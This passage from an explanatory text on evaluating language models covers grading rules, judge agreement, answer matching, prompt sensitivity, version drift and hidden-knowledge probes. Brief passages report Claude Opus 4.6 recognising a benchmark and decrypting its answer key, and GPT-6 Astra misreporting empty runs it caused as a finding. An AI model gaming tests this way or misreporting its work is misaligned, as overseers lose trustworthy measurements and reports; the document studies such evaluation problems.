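Other programs give partial credit for shared words. If the key reads "because he was afraid", the reply "out of fear" shares no words with it and scores zero. "Because he was not afraid" contains all four words of the key plus one more. The usual formula, F1, combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the key (4/5) with the share of the key's words that appear in the reply (4/4):

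F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 + 1) = 0.89

The wrong answer therefore gets a high score and the right one scores zero. Rule-based grading works much better for mathematics, where software can verify that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal.

Human graders can easily recognize a correct answer in different wording, such as "a quarter past twelve" for "12:15", but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree about borderline cases, so in the study of linguistic analysis, three graduate students marked each syntax tree and the majority decided. Someone also has to decide how to grade odd replies. In the dispute over grammar questions, one team counted a whole sentence ending in "C" as the answer C.

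A model judge takes the question and the reply and labels the reply correct or incorrect. Without an answer key, the judge has to solve the problem itself, for example by working out an arrival time, and it typically errs by accepting a plausible wrong answer. With the key, it only has to match "a quarter past twelve" to 12:15. Comparing a reply with a key is usually easier than solving the problem, but not always. If a task asks for any network that contains a loop, checking the reply for a loop is simpler than checking whether it has the same structure as a reference network.

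Long pieces of work, such as reports, seldom have one right answer. To grade them, testers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model marks one by one. The score is the share of criteria met, and it can be high even for work nobody could use. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 in only 36 per cent of tasks (0.95²⁰). In practice, the gap between the share of criteria met and the share of tasks that meet them all can be much wider. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria of any model, but met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks.

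### How well two graders agree

To find out whether a program or a model can replace human graders, researchers have it grade the same replies as people and count how often the grades agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. If a person marks 90 of 100 replies as right, a program that marks every reply as right agrees with the person 90 per cent of the time, although it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

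Scott's π corrects for the agreement that graders would reach by chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average share of replies that the two graders mark correct. For the program that approves everything, p is (0.90 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.95, so chance agreement is 0.905 and π is slightly below zero. The table compares this program with two other invented graders.

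| Grader | Right replies accepted (of 90) | Wrong replies rejected (of 10) | Raw agreement | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| Makes ten errors | 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Makes two errors | 89 | 9 | 98% | 0.89 |

Cohen's kappa, mentioned earlier in the comparison of grammar answers with probabilities, differs only in using each grader's own approval rate instead of the average. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two graders.

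### Matching answers instead of offering choices

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used Scott's π to compare grading methods. Their preferred method removes the options from a multiple-choice question. The tested model writes an answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference answer.

They first tried this on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, because software can check those answers reliably. They took answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how closely each method's grades agreed with the software's.

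| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer to a reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters does the same | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges without a reference | 0.72 |
| Tested model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Program compares the options' probabilities | 0.07 |

A model almost 400 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, graded better because it had the answer key. The fourth row shows why comparing total scores is not enough. Accepting or rejecting each option separately gave the tested model about 50 per cent, close to the 52 per cent it got by matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems it had solved.

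Recognising the right answer among four is a different and usually easier task than producing it. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the model chose the right answer but could not write it itself, so the low figure for multiple choice doesn't mean that the program misread the chosen letters. Multiple choice is a poor test only if the tester wants to know what the model can produce.

Another weakness of multiple choice is that the options can give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and 41 per cent on the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing gives 10. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options added in MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to spot. On an updated version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions with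 two options per question, the trained model scored 83 per cent.

These figures show that the clues exist but not that other models rely on them. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that is also given the question may not need the clues.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, the researchers graded replies from four leading models by hand. They spent an average of more than a minute on each reply and used web searches and calculators. Recent models that judged whether replies matched a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Model judges without a reference answer did worse.

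The choice of method also changed the ranking of models. Several of OpenAI's smaller GPT models rose when they had to write their own answers, while some open models fell. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, scores dropped by more than 20 per cent and the best model scored 60. Matching did not cost more than multiple choice. The models wrote longer replies when they were given options, often because they solved the problem first and then tried to reconcile their result with the list.

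Answer matching works only for questions with one clear answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the original questions to meet this requirement, which shifted the mix towards science and mathematics. The method therefore cannot simply replace multiple choice across a broad benchmark. It also does not suit translations, summaries or computer programs, which can be correct in many ways.

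### How much the wording of a prompt really matters

Many researchers have reported that trivial changes to a prompt, such as numbering the options instead of lettering them, can change a model's score and even its rank. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that rigid grading caused much of this. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions each time, and compared the usual scoring rules with grading by a language model that was given the correct answer.

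When a program compared the probabilities of the options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote its answers and the judge graded them, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

The middle columns of the next table show how similar the ranking of the models was from one wording to another, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. The last column gives the share of questions that received the same verdict under all 12 wordings in a separate check, in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

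| Benchmark | Ranking by usual rules | Ranking by model judge | Same verdict under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording may be mostly an artefact of evaluation. The first three rows are multiple-choice tests, which the usual rule scored by comparing probabilities rather than grading a written reply. Switching to the judge therefore changed how the model answered as well as how the researchers graded it. These rows support a slightly different claim, and show the same thing as Wang and colleagues' work on a larger scale.

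The last two rows are a cleaner test of grading, because both methods graded written answers. NarrativeQA asks about long stories, and its usual rule scores shared words. The judge made the rankings there much more stable. It made no difference on MATH, where the usual rule can recognise equivalent expressions. A rigid rule can therefore create false sensitivity that a well-designed rule avoids.

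The rankings are rough because every row except MATH compares only four models. With four models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

The last column shows that some sensitivity to wording is real. The prompt's wording affected whether Gemma 2 answered correctly on 48 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions, and whether GPT-4.1-mini did on 32 per cent of MATH questions. The researchers had switched off random sampling, so the changes came from the prompts. Average scores can stay stable because a wording that makes a model miss one question often helps it get another right. A tester can mostly ignore such changes when measuring a benchmark score, but not when checking whether a model can solve a particular problem.

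The 12 wordings also left the task unchanged, so the study gives no reason to doubt the effects of prompts that change it. For example, "Let's think step by step" changes what the model does before it answers, and the reworded faux pas question asked for a different kind of judgment.

### Credit for wrong or borrowed answers

A lenient judge accepts wrong answers, the opposite error from a rigid program that rejects correct ones. Chandak and colleagues found that over 80 per cent of the mistakes made by strong judges grading without a reference answer were of this lenient kind.

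This kind of error can narrow the gap between models as well as raise scores. Suppose that a judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. A model that answers half the questions correctly scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 57.5 per cent, and one that answers 80 per cent correctly scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80 per cent. The weaker model gains 7.5 points and the stronger one gains none, so a real lead of 30 points shrinks to 22.5.

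Model judges may also favour their own writing. Chandak and colleagues call this a significant problem for judges in general, but saw no sign of it when the judge only matched answers to a reference. Hua and colleagues' results are consistent with that. With the answer key, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored its own ARC-Challenge answers at 95.1 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini scored the same answers at 95.9 per cent.

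A long reply can also earn undeserved credit, because it can contain several candidate answers and a judge that finds the right one among them may accept the whole reply. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models can exploit answer matching in this way. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that a model that does well only with the model grader looks suspicious.

Even a perfect grader cannot tell from a final answer how the model got it. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a case from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, in which the model recognised the test and got the answers from the key. A grader that only compares answers would give those answers full marks.

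Anthropic, which makes Claude, searched the records of the runs for such unintended solutions. In the version of the test where several copies of the model worked together, an improved search flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Anthropic could establish that the leaks had little effect on this score only because it had examined how the model reached its answers.

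### Grading a model like an employee

Some recent tests use human graders again because the work is too varied for an answer key. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work on freelance projects with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system at the test's release did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects, while Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the rise reflects both better models and better elicitation.

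The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, analysing data centres and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to human work. The researchers still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece. The criteria that the models met may also have been the easier ones. But the researchers had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which made the remaining tasks harder overall.

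The two models were less evenly matched on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.1 scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. But 11 tasks with one attempt each are too few to show that the index ranked the models wrongly.

In one experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these empty runs, which were a result of under-elicitation, as an important finding about what the models could do. A grader who checked only whether the report contained a clear finding might have given it credit.

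In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead the benchmark index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A model can therefore rank high on the index without its work being good enough for Epoch.

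## Comparing model generations with the same prompts

When researchers compare two models, a prompt or grading rule that suits one of them better can create an apparent difference in ability or hide a real one, even if both models get the same prompt and rule. In 2023, a study that treated two versions of GPT-4 identically convinced many people that the model had become much worse in three months, although most of the evidence came from a change in its default answers and formatting.

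### Five hundred primes

Companies often update a model without changing its name. OpenAI kept the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 available to developers. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions of each model the same tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a number such as 17077 is prime, with instructions to think step by step.

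All 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent, and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would have scored zero. The faux pas stories had the same flaw, since they all had the same correct answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing, and that a change in the default guess had been mistaken for a loss of ability.

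Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The June result for GPT-4 confirms what Narayanan and Kapoor had found. Correct answers on composites made up 49.9 of the 51.1 points and correct answers on primes only 1.2, so the June version recognised only 2.4 per cent of the primes.

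The March result is harder to explain by guessing, because giving the same answer every time would score 50 per cent on the new set. The likely explanation is that the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that the last digit could not show that a number was composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A program that rejected these and called every other number prime would score about 84 per cent, the same as GPT-4 in March.

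That match shows how little arithmetic the score required, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Narayanan and Kapoor were less impressed by such answers. For 19997, the model listed the possible divisors and stated that none divided it evenly, without showing any of the divisions.

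### The missing steps

The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out steps, even when the prompt asked for them. Its average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to about four. Chen and colleagues also ran the test without the instruction to think step by step, and added a second task that no yes-or-no habit could explain. The model had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. These are GPT-4's scores in per cent:

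| Task | March, no steps requested | March, steps requested | June, no steps requested | June, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 59.6 | 84.0 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting happy numbers | 27.0 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 35.2 |

The two versions counted happy numbers about equally well without the instruction. When given it, the March version did far better, while the June version usually just gave a number. GPT-4 therefore mainly got worse at responding to one common instruction.

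In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor said that the capability was still there but that eliciting it took slightly different prompts. The table is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because neither prompt worked well in June. Showing that the June version had kept the ability would require finding a prompt with which it succeeded.

### Code with extra marks

The code test used 50 recent problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Chen and colleagues sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, and GPT-3.5's fell from 22 to 2.

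The June versions added three backticks and the word "python" before the program, and three more backticks after it. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but they are not valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole answer. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study counted this helpful formatting as a failure and never checked whether the code was correct.

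The revised study also reports the results with the extra text removed. GPT-4 solved 52 per cent of the problems in March and 70 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 46 to 48 per cent. In the score formula, e (the share of known answers given in a form that earns credit) had fallen sharply, while k (the share the model can do) had held steady or risen. The gain for GPT-4 is only nine problems out of 50, so it doesn't prove that the model had become a better programmer. But the prompt included an instruction to give only the code, and the June version was worse at following it.

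The team also tested a program called a LangChain agent, which used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions that draw on several articles. Its score rose from 1.2 per cent with the March version of GPT-4 to 37.8 per cent with the June version. Part of this improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the program couldn't read it because the reply wasn't in the format it required.

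### Why users had reason to complain

GPT-4's behaviour changed considerably, whether or not its abilities did. It answered 97.6 per cent of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 22.1 per cent in June. On questions from a medical licensing examination, its accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed, so the update corrected some errors and introduced others.

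Random sampling can also change answers, so Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8 per cent of the questions for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. The March and June versions disagreed with each other on 27 per cent, so sampling does not explain most of the difference between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can hurt users as much as a loss of ability would. People spend a lot of time finding prompts that work, and a program built on GPT-4 may break when the format of the answers changes. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but complained in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (2023) that OpenAI changed its models every few months without documenting the changes. Zou, one of the study's three authors, told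 Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 under different methods

Prompting the models differently can be just as misleading. In December 2023, Google presented its new model Gemini Ultra as the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. On its web page, Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0 per cent with GPT-4's 86.4 per cent and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. GPT-4 had answered after seeing five solved examples, while Gemini Ultra had written 32 chains of thought for each question.

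Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives figures for fairer comparisons:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| One answer without a chain of thought | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Most frequent answer from 32 chains of thought | 85.0 | about 87.3 |
| Google's combined method | 90.0 | 87.3 |

The combined method takes the most frequent answer if enough of the 32 chains reach it. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives without a chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions outside the test. This was the only one of the four methods that put Gemini Ultra ahead.

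Combining methods that score 84 and 85 per cent can give 90 when each does better on different questions. In an invented example, the chains agree well on 80 of 100 questions. The most frequent answer is right on 76 of those 80 and 9 of the other 20, for a total of 85. The direct answer is right on 70 of the 80 and 14 of the 20, for a total of 84. Using the most frequent answer for the 80 questions and the direct answer for the 20 gives 76 + 14 = 90.

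The method is legitimate, and Google applied it to both models in the report. The misleading comparison was between Gemini Ultra's results with the method that worked best for it and GPT-4's results with an ordinary prompt.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded within days. Its *Steering at the Frontier*, published on 12 December, reported that GPT-4 scored 89.1 per cent with Medprompt, the elaborate procedure first developed for medical questions. An extended version that also used simpler prompts scored 90.10 per cent, ahead of Gemini Ultra's 90.04 by about eight of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. This version also relied on confidence scores from GPT-4 that the public could not yet obtain.

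In the same exchange, Google and Microsoft reported very different scores for GPT-4 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Google measured 52.9 per cent with four examples in the prompt, while Microsoft measured 68.4 per cent with none. The companies may have tested different versions of GPT-4, so the prompt may not explain all of the difference. Gemini Ultra scored 53.2 per cent, just ahead of GPT-4 by Google's figure but 15 points behind it by Microsoft's.

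Google's table listed Gemini Pro, a smaller model in the family, at 79.1 per cent on MMLU with the combined method, against 70 for GPT-3.5 with five examples. Google measured only 71.8 when Gemini Pro also got five examples, so most of the nine-point lead came from the prompting method. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside team's evaluation, put Gemini Pro slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

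### One prompt for all or the best prompt for each

Giving every model the same prompt keeps the conditions equal, but the prompt may suit one generation better than another. Nori and colleagues found that the five worked examples that were standard for GPT-4 lowered o1-preview's score on medical questions. A plain prompt can instead favor the newer model. When Beguš and colleagues compared models from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview on linguistic analysis, only o1-preview reasoned at length without being told to.

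Sometimes a model cannot respond properly to the shared prompt. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 25 models and 313 people the same kind of question in four languages. In one item, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn. The lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether he got the money. Using the same wording made sense because the aim was to compare models with people. But the models ranged from GPT-5 to a version of DistilBERT, a small older model, that answers questions by copying a span of its input text. This version cannot answer "no" unless the text contains that word, so a wrong answer from it is hardly evidence about its reasoning.

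The alternative, finding the best prompt for each model, comes closer to measuring capability, but the result then also depends on how much effort the tester puts into each model's prompts. Microsoft's researchers spent a couple of days on GPT-4's prompts, and a fair comparison would have needed similar work on Gemini Ultra.

Choosing the best of many prompts also inflates the score by chance. Suppose a model is right half the time whatever the wording, and a tester tries 200 wordings on 100 new questions each. The best wording would still score about 64 per cent. To avoid this error, the tester has to choose the prompt using one set of questions and measure its score on another.

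### Averaging over hundreds of wordings

A third option is to use many prompts and average the results. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the new versions by hand, which left about 200 wordings per task. For another 14 tasks, they used wordings from other researchers. They tested 20 models, mostly small open ones.

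The ranking of the models often depended on the prompt's wording. On one task, the model T0pp came first with one wording and ninth with another. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, is 1 if every wording ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have little in common. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

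Small changes in wording had large effects, and the direction could differ between models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 percentage points on average and raised a larger one's by 46. A tester who tried only "excludes" would therefore have badly misjudged how the two models compare.

Some of this sensitivity probably comes from the grading. In one task, the model had to say which of two words rhymes with a third. Replacing a comma with a colon in the question raised text-davinci-002's score from 8 to 85 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so many replies were probably in a form the scoring script rejected. That fits Hua and colleagues' finding that rankings become more stable when a language model grades the answers. Each wording was also tested on only 100 questions, so some of the reordering among models of similar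 ability is random.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on its purpose. A company that will build one fixed prompt into its product should compare models by their maximum score. The average is more useful for developers who want to know how well a new model copes with different wordings. For a chatbot that many people will use in their own words, the team proposes a combined score:

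combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a task that asks for a rhyming word, the Falcon model scored 0.74 with its best wording but averaged 0.17 across all wordings. Its combined score, which penalizes the 0.57 gap between the two, is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. This large penalty makes sense for a chatbot but not for a product with a fixed prompt, which would never use the bad wordings.

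Averaging over wordings makes a comparison depend less on any one of them, but the set as a whole can still favor some models. If none of the 200 wordings lets the models reason before answering, the average will be stable but too low for models that need to write out steps.

### Letting software look for the prompts

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tried to equalise the tester's effort by automating the search for good prompts. They compared the standard prompt of Stanford's HELM rankings with four alternatives on six models and seven benchmarks. One alternative only reformatted the standard prompt, and one asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two programs built the others by collecting examples the model had solved correctly, trying different sets of them on practice questions and keeping the best set. One program also rewrote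 the instructions.

With the best of the five methods for each model, scores rose by about 6 percentage points on average, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The top two models overall were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 Mini. Here are some of their scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | o3 Mini, standard | Claude, standard | o3 Mini, best | Claude, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
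| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 34.0 | 21.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.6 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 64.1 |

Claude overtook o3 Mini on the first two benchmarks, but its new leads are within the margin of error, which is roughly 3 points for each score. The disappearance of a 13-point gap on medical calculations is a firmer result. On GPQA, however, better prompts widened o3 Mini's lead. A clearer reversal occurred on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than 6 points ahead.

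o3 Mini was the only one of the six models that reasons by default, and it gained the least overall. The standard prompt had thus compared a model that reasoned with five that mostly answered at once. Asking for steps raised the average score from 61.4 to 66.2 per cent, while the elaborate searches raised it only to 66.3. For these models, a shared prompt that let all of them reason was nearly as good as a separate search for each.

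The search could also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, one program found a prompt that reduced Llama 3.3's score from 64.7 to 56.5 per cent, possibly because it had only 70 practice questions to work with. Even the best prompt found may not be the best possible. Aali and colleagues chose the best method for each model by its score on the final test, which slightly inflates the gains.

Automating the prompt search does make the effort measurable. Each search cost less than $10, and the team used the same procedure for every model. The team warns that its results could encourage companies to tune prompts just to improve their rankings, and suggests that testers agree on families of prompts and report how much they searched.

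### Old models and conclusions about "AI"

To interpret these comparisons, readers need to know which model the researchers tested and how, but published research often leaves this out. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimated that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Of the full texts on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2 per cent disclose whether reasoning was on.

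To measure how far the tested models were behind the best available ones, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. A paper's gap is the difference in score between the model it tested and the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

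The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between those two Claude models. This figure covers 12,668 papers, many of which give no testing date, so the researchers had to estimate it. For the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Errors in the estimated test dates could explain part of the difference. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that researchers tested a model with 140 points in spring 2025, when the best model had 144. If the test were wrongly dated to autumn, when the best model had 150, the gap would appear to be 10 points instead of 4. The two groups of papers may also differ in other ways, since researchers who record their test dates may be more careful to use recent models. Both figures show that the typical study tested a model below the best available, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

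Another cause besides delay is that researchers choose cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already available, and run them without tools or reasoning. To illustrate how such choices combine, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply estimated losses on a programming benchmark and arrive at about 12 per cent of the best system's performance. They acknowledge that several of these estimates compare different models as well as different settings. For example, the supposed effect of tools comes from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. The calculation therefore has the same problem as Google's comparison on MMLU, and the 12 per cent figure is only an illustration.

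VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for reporting the model version and how the testers elicited its answers. A model's name alone is not enough to identify the version. In the GPT-4 dispute, "GPT-4" referred to two versions that responded very differently to the same instruction.

Gringras and Salahshoor do not call the older findings false, writing that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A study that finds diagnostic errors in GPT-4o mini may be right about that model, and a newer model may make the same errors. To find out, someone has to repeat the study with the newer model, which requires knowing the original prompts and settings.

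## What models can do beyond their prompted answers

Even a complete record of the model version, prompt and settings describes only one way of asking. To find out how much of a model's ability that one way misses, researchers can read the model's internal activity, sample hundreds of answers to the same prompt, train the model further or give it tools. These methods often reveal more ability than a single prompted answer does, but they can also give the model help it did not have before.

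### Who makes the Volvo B58?

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models store facts that they do not express. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) were given about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess and where only one answer is right. For example, when the prompt asks which company makes the Volvo B58, Google's Gemma 2 gives the answer "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

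The researchers define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes while processing a question and an answer. The team trained it on other questions so that the probe could not learn the tested facts. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

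These are Gemma 2's scores for the bus question:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

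Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer scores higher in three pairs when answers are ranked by the probability of writing them, in five when ranked by the probability of "True" (a tie doesn't count), and in all eight when ranked by the probe.

For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers, used a model to mark them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. On average it was 40 per cent higher, so a K of 0.50 would become 0.70. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score was always the probability the model gave to "True" when asked to check an answer, so asking a model to check answers recovers some knowledge that asking for the answer misses.

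On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never written it. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking of one correct answer and four wrong ones would put the correct one first a fifth of the time. But the probe's training gave it no obvious bias towards answers the model never writes. Its correct training examples were the model's own top answers, and its wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, so a bias towards likely answers would have lowered the reference answer's ranking.

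This hidden knowledge is hard to use. When the probe picked the best of 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy averaged 23.7 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the model's ordinary answer. It would have been 32.0 per cent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. If a model can rank the correct answer but never writes it, the ranking does not by itself count as a capability to answer the question.

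### When the stated answer is better

Measuring a model without asking it a question can also make it look worse. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared ten open models' multiple-choice answers about probability with their next-word probabilities. In one pair of tests, the model either chooses the probability that two dice add up to 7 or continues a text that ends just before the total. 7 is the most likely total, so it should also be the most probable continuation.

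The models mostly answered the questions correctly, but their next-word probabilities often favoured an unlikely outcome. In one example, the prompt gave statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers. Based on these, a worker called Sam was most likely to have burnout (14.56 per cent, compared with 10.54 per cent for anxiety). Llama 3.3 correctly chose 11 per cent as the probability of anxiety. But when it completed a sentence about Sam's most likely condition, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99 per cent. It then worked out the correct figures for all three conditions but still concluded that anxiety was the most likely.

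The completion test is harder than the multiple-choice question because the model must compute three weighted averages and compare them before it has written any steps, while the multiple-choice question needs only one average. In the simpler dice results, Llama 3.3 gave the six faces nearly equal probabilities, but mentioning an earlier, unrelated roll distorted them. However, a next-word probability is a prediction about text, and people who write about dice may not choose their numbers at random.

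The models' stated answers are therefore better evidence of what they can work out about probability, just as Gemma 4's answers about grammar were more accurate than its string probabilities. Mondal and colleagues still have a practical point, because a model that passes the multiple-choice test may write a misleading diagnosis.

### A hundred tries instead of one

A simpler method is to sample many answers instead of one. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try and the tries are independent, the probability that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Its pass@100 is therefore about 87 per cent, although a tester who tried once would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing it fail.

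In practice, nobody knows the chance per try, so testers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

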